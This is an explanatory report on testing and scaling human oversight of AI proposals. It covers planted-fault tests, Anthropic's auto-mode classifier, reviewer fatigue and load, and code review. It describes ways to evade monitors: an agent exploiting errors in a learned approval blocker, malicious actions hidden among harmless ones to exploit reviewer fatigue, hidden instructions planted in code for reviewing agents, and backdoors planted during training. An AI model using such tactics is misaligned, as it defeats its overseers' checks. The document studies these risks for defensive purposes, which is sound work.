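In Hossain and colleagues' test of approval screens, reviewers caught 45% of harmful requests with the plainest screen and 76% with the one organised around consequences, while the false-alarm rate rose from 8% to 14%. These rates imply that sensitivity rose from about 1.3 to 1.8 and the criterion fell from about 0.75 to 0.19. Reviewers using the consequence-based screen were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but they were also more willing to reject any request. The catch rate alone would not have separated these two effects.

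### How many faults to plant

If the engineer misses a share m of faults and her verdicts are independent, the chance that she catches all n planted faults is (1 − m)ⁿ. With 30 faults and a miss rate of 9.5%, this chance is 5%. So if she catches all 30, the utility can be 95% confident only that she misses fewer than about one fault in ten. If she catches all of 300, this upper limit on her miss rate falls to about 1%. When she catches every planted fault, the limit is roughly 3/n.

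The range is also wide when she misses some. If she misses three of 30 bad proposals, her true miss rate could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. If she misses 30 of 300, the range narrows to about 7% to 14%.

If one engineer reviews one planted fault a week, 300 faults would take almost six years, and by then the network, the planning system and perhaps the engineer would have changed. Ten engineers reviewing one a week each would finish in about seven months, but their average catch rate might not show that one of them approves everything.

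The faults also have to vary, because 300 versions of an empty tank would measure only how well she spots empty tanks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults in programming tasks. The share of people who found and fixed them ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

Even with a precise catch rate, the utility can't predict how many bad plans will run unless it also knows what share of submitted plans are bad. With a catch rate of 90%, if 2% of submitted plans are bad, two in every 1,000 will be false approvals. If the search for cheap plans raises the share of bad ones to 60%, 60 in every 1,000 will be false approvals.

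### Faults that have already passed a selection

A test with planted faults overstates how much protection the engineer provides if the real faulty plans she sees have already been selected for being likely to win approval. Suppose 90% of bad plans have a fault that her charts show, and she catches 95% of these. The other 10% have a hidden fault, and she catches 5% of them. If the utility plants 1,000 faulty plans in these proportions, she catches 860, or 86%.

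Now the utility adds a filter that predicts her verdicts and catches each kind of fault at the same rate she does. Of 1,000 real bad plans, the filter lets through 45 with visible faults and 95 with hidden ones. When she reviews these 140, she catches about 43 of those with visible faults and five of those with hidden ones, or 34% in total. If the utility added a second such filter, she would catch about 7% of the bad plans that reached her.

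The filter is still useful because it removes 860 bad plans before she sees them. But a utility that relied on the 86% catch rate from its test would expect about 20 false approvals among the remaining 140 plans and get about 92. An approval search would widen the gap further. Wen and colleagues' reviewers made more false approvals after the language model was trained for approval, so a catch rate measured before the training would have been too high.

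A fairer test would add the faulty plans to the system's pool of candidates and test the engineer only on those the system selects. The utility could also pay a separate team to write bad plans that she will approve. Both methods can only test for faults that someone has thought of, and nobody would have planted reversed flow before it first turned the water brown. Bad plans that were approved in the past are the most realistic test material, but a well-run utility should have few of them.

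### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a planted-fault test on 1,053 people. Claude Code is a coding agent that used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic wanted to compare users' decisions with those of *auto mode*, in which an AI classifier allows or blocks actions instead.

The company hired professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

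The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands (89.6%), so the testers would have added very little to the classifier.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at a random point in the session. If the placement wasn't random, some of the drop may come from differences between testers, since those who click through fastest may also see the most prompts.

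Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use and reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. It suggests that many users click through the prompts by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands. Either explanation could produce a 97% approval rate, but the results with planted commands support Anthropic's reading. The 39% is not a catch rate, because a user may reject a sound plan after changing their mind, but it does suggest that people give plans more thought than single commands.

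#### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of auto mode. Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder go ahead without a check, and a classifier judges the rest. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

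The classifier runs a quick filter that errs towards blocking, then a slower stage that reconsiders whatever the filter blocked. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic measured the false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, and the misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised.

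With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. On 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, the full classifier missed 5.7%. The two sets involved different kinds of action, so their miss rates aren't directly comparable, but the difference is a reason to distrust a catch rate measured only on invented faults. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

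Anthropic later had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, write attacks on the classifier and keep some of them secret. The classifier's miss rate on all the attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. A utility should also keep some planted faults secret, because testing the engineer on the same faults she trained on will mostly measure her memory.

#### What the comparison can support

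Anthropic used the study to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans from 14 August 2026. The company had a commercial interest in the result, because agents that don't wait for permission can work longer. It says business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

The published results give no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier in this trial. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The low false-alarm rate in the earlier tests makes this less of a worry, but Anthropic had changed the classifier since then.

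Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The study provides little evidence about complex plans. The planted command was a single line, clearly dangerous to anyone who read it and knew what it did, so the test mainly measured whether people were paying attention. A plan can be harmful even when every line looks fine, and neither the testers nor the classifier had to judge one like that. The classifier's 89% is therefore no reason to expect a similar system to catch the brown-water plan. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

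Catch rates for permission prompts also vary too much between studies for 13.6% to be a general figure. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who decided case by case approved 96 of 238 actions that went too far, and so caught about 60%. In an early sample of 94 participants, those who had written rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers caught 45% with the plainest screen, but half of all requests in that study were harmful, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous prompt in a whole session. The utility therefore has to measure its own engineer under her usual conditions.

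### People who review whole plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people recruited online an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. It wrote a plan for each task, then carried it out in a simulation. Three plans were sound and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct each action as it ran, some could do both and some could do neither. Every participant said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

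The 127 people who could not edit the plans provide the clearest evidence, because they all judged the same plans. Depending on the task and group, 3% to 21% of them distrusted a flawed plan, and 3% to 19% distrusted a sound one. The average was about 13% in both cases, so as a group they showed no ability to tell the flawed plans from the sound ones.

One flawed plan put two currency transactions into a single step, so the assistant carried out only one of them and failed every time. At most a fifth of either group distrusted the plan. Another plan that the researchers rated as flawed led to the right result more than 70% of the time, so trusting it was less of a mistake than the rating suggests.

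Editing raised the currency plan's success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it lowered the average quality of all three sound plans. For a task about setting alarms, the success rate fell from around 90% to around 80%. Correcting actions one at a time helped most when the assistant tended to pick the wrong travel itinerary from a list, where success rose from about 5% to more than 20%. A reviewer who can change a plan can therefore make it better or worse, so the utility should test her edits as well as her verdicts.

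#### Checking along the way

People might do better if they checked the work at several points. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. Their 48 participants reviewed simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. In one condition participants checked only the final result, and in the other they also checked at intermediate points. The researchers chose these points with a formula that minimises the expected total time, based on the chance that each step is correct and the time needed to check the work, find an error and redo the steps after it.

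Intermediate checks cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early but increased it by 4.5% when it came late.

These results measure time and preference, not the share of errors that participants caught. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to look for one. Most agreed that the checks helped prevent harmful errors, but people don't judge their own reviewing very reliably.

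#### Confidence is a poor substitute for a test

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, a participant read in an agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

The researchers then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than with the old screen. People who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent had followed a reasonable process. Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, but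 a utility that asked its engineer whether new charts had helped could easily get a misleading answer.

Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar problem in a larger study. They asked 36 people to each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks didn't detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

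The time participants spent on a task was a better guide to whether they had dealt with the fault than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the difference must be the time it took to fix the code. Beginners in the programming language resolved 17% of the faults and advanced programmers 57%, but one group had only six people and the other seven. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that a utility should choose reviewers who know water networks well, even if they have seldom used AI.

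In the same study, participants resolved a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The group with the task in between had only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But if one failure makes a reviewer alert for the next task only, planting two faults close together will give too high a catch rate. The utility should space planted faults out and be cautious about results obtained just after a real failure.

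### Automation bias, fatigue and loss of skill

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on it in 2010, mostly from fields such as aviation. They distinguished errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't point it out, from errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's wrong advice. They linked both to people shifting their attention to other tasks when a machine seems reliable. Both experts and beginners made these errors, and simple practice didn't eliminate them.

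The engineer makes an error of omission if she doesn't check the direction of flow because no alarm has gone off. She makes an error of commission if she notices that a tank is oddly low but approves the plan because the system recommends it. The utility could measure the recommendation's effect by giving a faulty plan to some engineers with the recommendation and to others without it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the recommendation.

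*Approval fatigue* sets in when people have approved so many requests that they stop reading them closely. The drop in the catch rate among Anthropic's testers looks like an example. Some people also decide that close reading isn't worth the effort. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners told interviewers that they skip an agent's displayed reasoning because reading it takes too much time or attention. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who mostly relied on spot checks.

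To measure fatigue, the utility can plant faults at random times and compare the engineer's catch rate at the start of a shift with her rate at the end. If her rate recovers after a break, then breaks, shorter shifts or fewer proposals should help.

Neither will help if the engineer has lost the skill to judge a plan. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which argues that the more work a system does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared in the rare cases when she has to step in. After five years of approving plans, the engineer may no longer be able to write one, and a colleague who joined last year may never have learned. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. Much of their evidence about AI agents comes from early studies and self-reports, so it isn't clear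 how quickly skill declines or how much practice would preserve it. A utility could find out for its own staff by keeping its planted-fault records for several years.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that training on a tired reviewer's approvals favours confident, easily skimmed summaries, which invite even less scrutiny. They therefore want developers to check approvals against an independent measure of how well people review. Planted faults provide such a measure. For example, if the engineer catches a much smaller share of them at night, the utility can leave her night-time approvals out of the training data.

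Mitchell and colleagues warn that testing reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to judge performance. An engineer who fears for her job may start rejecting every unusual plan, which would raise her catch rate but deprive the city of good plans. The utility would see this in her false-alarm rate if it planted sound plans as well as faulty ones.

### What the EU AI Act requires

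Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to automation bias, and intervene in, override or reverse what the system does. The Act's high-risk uses include AI that serves as a safety component in the water supply, so the engineer's system might count as high-risk.

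These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether an overseer can realistically meet their demands at each decision. A utility could train its engineer, warn her about automation bias and give her a button to reject plans, and still not know how many bad plans she approves.

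## Matching the number of proposals to the time for review

An engineer's catch rate on planted faults tells the utility something only if she has as much time for each real proposal as she had in the test. Whether she does depends on her *load*:

load = arrival rate × average review time / number of reviewers.

If eight proposals arrive an hour and the reviewer, working alone, spends six minutes (0.1 hours) on each, her load is 0.8, meaning she spends 80% of her time reviewing. At a load above 1, proposals arrive faster than she can check them. Her load was 4 when the system revised its plan every five minutes and each revision needed 20 minutes for a proper check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) treats a load of at most 1 as the condition for real review, and warns that fatigue can reduce a reviewer's capacity below what an organisation has planned for.

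A load below 1 can still mean long waits, because proposals don't arrive evenly. When several come at once, a queue forms, and a busy engineer has little spare time to clear it. Suppose proposals arrive at random, she reviews them in order of arrival, and her review times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of six minutes, so many are short and a few are long. In the long run, each new proposal then has an average of load / (1 − load) others ahead of it, including the one she is reviewing. Each of those takes her another six minutes on average.

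| Proposals per hour | Load | Proposals ahead of a new one | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 4 minutes |
| 8 | 0.8 | 4 | 24 minutes |
| 9 | 0.9 | 9 | 54 minutes |
| 9.5 | 0.95 | 19 | 114 minutes |
| 10 or more | 1 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Going from 8 to 9.5 proposals an hour increases the reviewer's work by 19% but makes the wait nearly five times as long, at 114 minutes. The backlog behind that wait takes many shifts to build up, so waits would be shorter if she started each morning with an empty queue.

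The spread of review times also affects how long proposals wait. If eight proposals arrived an hour and every review took exactly six minutes, the average wait would be 12 minutes. If nine proposals in ten took two minutes and the tenth took 42, the average review would still take six minutes, but the average wait would be an hour because other proposals queue behind the long reviews. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this problem for work that AI drafts and people check, where extra time spent checking one draft also delays the other tasks in the queue.

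A second engineer sharing the queue would cut the wait at 9.5 proposals an hour from 114 minutes to less than two. That is a good reason to hire one, but a planning system can double its output overnight, much faster than a utility can double its staff of qualified engineers.

### Delay, less care or fewer reviews

If the utility neither hires nor slows the system down, one possible result is delay. At 12 proposals an hour, a lone engineer who keeps spending six minutes on each falls behind by two an hour and ends an eight-hour shift with about 16 unread. Delay is the safest outcome if yesterday's plan can keep running, though the demand forecast behind a proposal may be out of date by the time she reaches it.

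The reviewer can also take less care. If she cuts her average review to four minutes, her load at 12 proposals an hour falls back to 0.8. This can happen without anyone deciding it, and the queue will look healthy because its statistics don't measure how carefully she reviews. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

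The reviewer in *Queue & AI* weighs the delay to other work against the expected loss from an error she misses. She skips the check if a draft's perceived risk is below a threshold. Above it, her review time grows with the logarithm of perceived risk, so each tenfold increase in that risk adds the same number of minutes. When the queue is busier, each minute of review delays more work, so the threshold rises. This may be a sensible way to ration attention, but it depends on how risky a draft looks. The brown-water plan looks routine, so it would be among the first she stops reviewing when she gets busy.

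Finally, the utility can let some proposals run without her, or have software approve them.

### A company that doubled its output

One software company relieved the strain in all three ways. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A *pull request* is a bundle of code changes that a developer submits for review, and *merging* it adds the changes to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

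Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. The main estimate of its effect, which compares developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same months, is a 46% increase. Two stricter methods gave average increases of about 14% and 18%. Neither was statistically significant at the 5% level, but these methods tend to understate an effect that grows with use.

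The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. One would expect this pattern from people short of time, though it doesn't prove neglect, since a reviewer may read carefully and still approve without comment.

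In 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit (the first saved change) to merge. That figure fell in 2026, mainly because more changes bypassed human reviewers. For changes that received a written human comment, it rose from 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026.

Despite this, the usual measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers who had merged an AI-written change were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have simply been busier.

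He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it supports little more than that. A developer reverts a change only after somebody has noticed a fault and traced it. The check for follow-up fixes covered at most 14 days, and for changes merged in early 2026, when human review was scarcest, the data ended within four months. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that nobody understands adds to maintenance costs only when somebody has to change it. The researchers had no data on incidents or maintenance costs. Rapid growth in the number of new changes also lowers the share that are reverts. The water utility would have the same difficulty with a schedule that wears out its pumps in five years instead of 15, since a year of records would show lower electricity bills and no breakdowns.

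### How much of the extra code reaches users

Merged pull requests come partway along the route from writing code to publishing software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub along the whole of it. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, produced

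- 17.3 times as many lines of code
- 2.8 times as many commits
- 2.5 times as many pull requests
- 1.3 times as many releases, meaning packaged versions for people to use.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each stage, including review. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. At this elasticity, if a stage gave the two equal weight, doubling the AI output without changing human effort would raise the result by about 21%, and unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%.

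The working paper doesn't show how much of this is due to review. People also have to decide what to build and when to release it, and some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, and their data leave out most software that companies write for internal use. In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in the apps' total use during their first three months. The review bottleneck may be useful if it is holding back software that few people want.

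### What it costs to watch every action

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt to calculate the human time needed to keep an AI system from ever doing something unacceptable. They trained agents by reinforcement learning to play three Atari games. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one before it took effect. The agent received a penalty for each attempt. After about four and a half hours, a classifier called the Blocker, trained on the person's decisions, took over and the game ran at full speed.

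Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined one for each game: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner the death rate fell 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

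For comparison, the researchers penalised other agents for catastrophes without blocking them, and those agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the agent seemed to forget how bad the forbidden zone was after staying away for a while, so it had to go back in to relearn.

Road Runner was harder because an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the easy first level, where it scores more points than it would on the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the corner and waited for the Coyote, in a position unlike anything in the Blocker's training data. The death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The agent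 had exploited errors in a prediction of human approval, as best-of-n does when n is too large.

The cost formula counts the human hours needed to train the Blocker:

C = t × ρ × N.

The total human time is t × ρ × N, where t is the time a person spends on each observation, ρ is the number of observations a person has to watch for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, for a total of a little over four hours.

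But ρ was low only because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once the agent learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days of uninterrupted watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and many ledges to fall from, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year. They concluded that the method as they had built it would not scale to most other Atari games, let alone to anything more varied.

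The formula is even less practical for the water network. If one plan in 1,000 is bad and the engineer spends six minutes on each plan, reviewing enough plans to see 120 bad ones would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. At one plan a night, it would take more than 300 years.

Saunders and colleagues suggested lowering N with classifiers that learn from fewer examples, and lowering ρ by having agents seek out catastrophes early. Planting faults lowers ρ in a similar way. They also suggested calling the person only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar situation, but the system that decides when to call must then never miss a new kind of catastrophe. All the catastrophes in their experiment were easy to foresee and could be avoided at the last moment, and the overseer needed no skill at the game. Six minutes may not be enough to review a plan whose harm appears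 only later.

### Deciding which proposals deserve attention

Nobody can review every action, so the utility needs a rule for which ones the engineer reviews. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, recommends letting an automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions. People should still review actions that are irreversible, high-impact or novel, that affect outsiders, or that the system has low confidence in.

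Reversibility is a good first test of whether an action needs approval in advance, because a reversible action can be corrected later. The action's effects have to be reversible too. The engineer can close a valve again in a minute, but that won't undo the release of rust from the old iron main.

The utility can assess *stakes* by estimating how much harm an hour of review prevents. Suppose 1% of routine pump changes are bad, each bad change costs £200, and a six-minute review catches half of them. An hour of review then prevents £10 of harm. If 1% of valve operations on a trunk main are bad, at £50,000 each, and a 20-minute review catches half, an hour of review prevents £750. The reviewer should therefore check every trunk-main operation before any pump changes. These estimates depend on guesses, and the chance that a plan is bad is hardest to guess for unusual plans.

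Both rules let some proposals through without review, and the AI system can come to favour those proposals. If training rewards quick approval, the system will shift towards plans that count as low-risk. The brown-water plan would get through even without this shift, because each of its three operations is routine. The utility should therefore classify each plan as a whole, based on the equipment it affects rather than the system's description of it.

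*Random audit* gives some protection because the proposer can't predict which plans the engineer will examine. If she audits 5% of the unwatched plans and 20 of them are bad, she has a 64% chance of examining at least one bad plan. If she recognises only half of the bad plans she examines, her chance of discovering the problem falls to about 40%. Audits can therefore reveal that the unwatched lane is unsafe, but they are unlikely to stop any particular bad plan, since on average 19 of the 20 will run without being examined.

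#### A model of a tiring reviewer

How much to send also depends on how quickly the engineer tires. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, published by the independent researcher Emre Turan in June 2026, simulates a guard that gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person. (The reviewers whose moderate agreement the paper reports were language models playing different roles, not people.) The simulated person's chance of catching a dangerous action at the ℓ-th review is

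r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is her capacity. If C is 25, she makes no mistakes in her first 25 reviews, catches 80% of dangerous actions by the 35th and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

With that capacity, the best policy is to send the reviewer 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones get through. If the guard sends everything, 57% get through. Safety therefore improves as the guard sends more actions, up to a point, and then declines. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send rises to 72%.

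The inverted U comes from a model, as Turan acknowledges. He assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people. Approval fatigue is real, but nobody knows whether it follows this curve. He also labelled the actions himself and judged that about two thirds of them needed approval or blocking, a far higher share than in ordinary work.

The result depends on two further features of the model. First, the risk score is better than chance. If it weren't, sending every proposal for review would be best under the same formula, because even an exhausted reviewer who catches one dangerous action in five is better than none. Second, the reviewer sees some of the extra proposals before dangerous ones, and they tire her. If she reviewed the riskiest proposals first, adding safer ones at the end of her list could not make her miss the earlier ones. A utility that collects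 a day's proposals can sort them this way, but one that needs answers within minutes usually can't.

The model also suggests that an attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. If it sends 26%, the attack doesn't begin to work until there are about 100 harmless actions.

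*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum load for each reviewer, set separately for each level of risk. When the proposals exceed that load, the organisation has to slow the system, pause its less important agents or add reviewers. This seems right, because otherwise a busy engineer will keep up by reading less.

### Whether people should still review code

Some programmers would go further and stop requiring human review of most code. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that requiring people to approve AI-written code is a dead end. Review already took 10% to 15% of developers' time at large organisations, and studies at Microsoft found that it rarely caught deep errors. AI-written code looks plausible even when it is wrong, so people approve it because it reads well and passes its tests. As AI writes code faster, the review queue grows and approval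 becomes less meaningful.

He would have an independent agent check every change. People would handle high-risk changes, new architectural decisions, regulated code that a named person must answer for, and cases where the agents report that they are unsure.

Monperrus lists several objections himself. An agent may approve a faulty change without any sign of doubt, and one built on the same model as the agent that wrote the code may share its blind spots. An attacker can also hide instructions to the reviewing agent inside the code, and he says no complete defence against this exists. He proposes using several different agents and specialised security reviewers. He also answers the objection that only people can judge architecture and ethics, saying that line-by-line review was never a good place to judge them.

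His case against hurried human approval is stronger than his case for the replacement. He presents no new experiment, and much of his evidence is about how well agents write and repair code, which is a different skill from judging it. The software company's stable revert rate is consistent with his view, but it would also be consistent with hidden faults slowly building up.

Human review also keeps people familiar with the code, a benefit that bug counts don't measure. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used language models to help analyse 3,100 blog posts and forum threads on the subject. Some programmers warned that developers who stop reviewing also stop understanding what they are responsible for. Monperrus proposes that agents write explanations on demand, but these help only people who read them. Agarwal and colleagues concluded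 that how AI affects software through review depends on a team's expertise and how it organises the work. Their material records what people say they do, so this is a theory for others to test.

Programmers have not clearly moved toward Monperrus's position either. In the same researchers' sample of public GitHub projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. The trend was the opposite at the company with the productivity target, and another study that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that individual reviewers became more lenient over time. Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as review. In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written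 ones. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

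## Judging when a plan is easier to check than to make

Having a reviewer approve a proposed plan saves work only if checking the plan is easier than making one, whether the reviewer is a person or an AI agent.

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led the alignment team at OpenAI, proposed a strategy for *alignment research*, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. The strategy depends on ideas being easier to check than to produce. Leike doubted that people had to finish the research unaided. He suggested that they could build an AI system just capable enough to propose better alignment methods, and spend their own time judging its proposals. He asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would look like, and then the best of 1,000,000. As with the water plans, the larger search could give a worse result if the judge's errors favour bad ideas.

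### Leike's evidence

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many areas of life. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play. Shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and employers can judge an employee's work in much less time than it took to do.

His most detailed example was NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while four reviewers together spend about 12 hours reviewing it. Yet when the conference had two committees judge the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject.

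The two committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Together with the agreement rate of about 77%, this implies that each committee accepted about 23% of the papers. Two committees that picked 23% at random would agree about 65% of the time (0.23² + 0.77²). Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers were right, since two people can miss the same problem.

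Leike also appealed to the belief, held by most computer scientists, that some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find. For example, it is hard to find the two large primes that were multiplied to produce a number, but easy to check them by multiplying. The engineer can't use this belief to determine whether her water plans are quick to check, because it concerns only problems whose answers are already known to be.

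He also gave exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't measure what is in the pills, and the market is full of poor products. He acknowledged that his supporting examples don't prove the claim for alignment research, and that a proposal built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than an honest one.

### Proofs, programs, forecasts and plans with one chance

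A mathematical proof fits Leike's claim best. A reader can check each step without knowing how anyone thought of it, and software can do so if the proof is written formally. The reader still has to make sure the theorem is the one she needed.

A program is easy to check against tests, but the tests cover only the cases somebody included. Leike wondered whether checking is still easier when the reviewer is afraid to run the code because it might contain a hidden attack. He suggested that rewriting the code from scratch might then be easier than finding the flaw. He also described how somebody who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in an AI model. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick could read the training code carefully and see nothing wrong.

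Checking the plan is difficult because the engineer has to rule out every serious fault, including those nobody listed, whereas the planner needs to find only one plan that meets its listed requirements. The engineer can look up on a chart whether the eastern tank stays above half full, but confirming that nothing else goes wrong means checking every pipe, pump and valve.

A *forecast* is easy to check after the event. Before then, the reviewer has to rely on the forecaster's record, which must be very long if the harm is rare. Suppose the system's forecast is that fewer than one in 1,000 of its plans will burst a main. By the 3/n rule, the utility would need about 3,000 nightly plans without a burst, or more than eight years of them, to be 95% confident of this. Even then, the record would be evidence only about similar plans.

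A *plan with one chance* may have no useful record. Suppose the system proposes to supply the city from a different river, saving £2 million a year. The new water is slightly more corrosive. Over 18 months it strips the mineral coating inside old lead pipes, and lead starts to reach people's taps. The effect appears long after the engineer approves the plan, and she can't try the new river on the whole city first. The system may also have learned more about water chemistry than she has.

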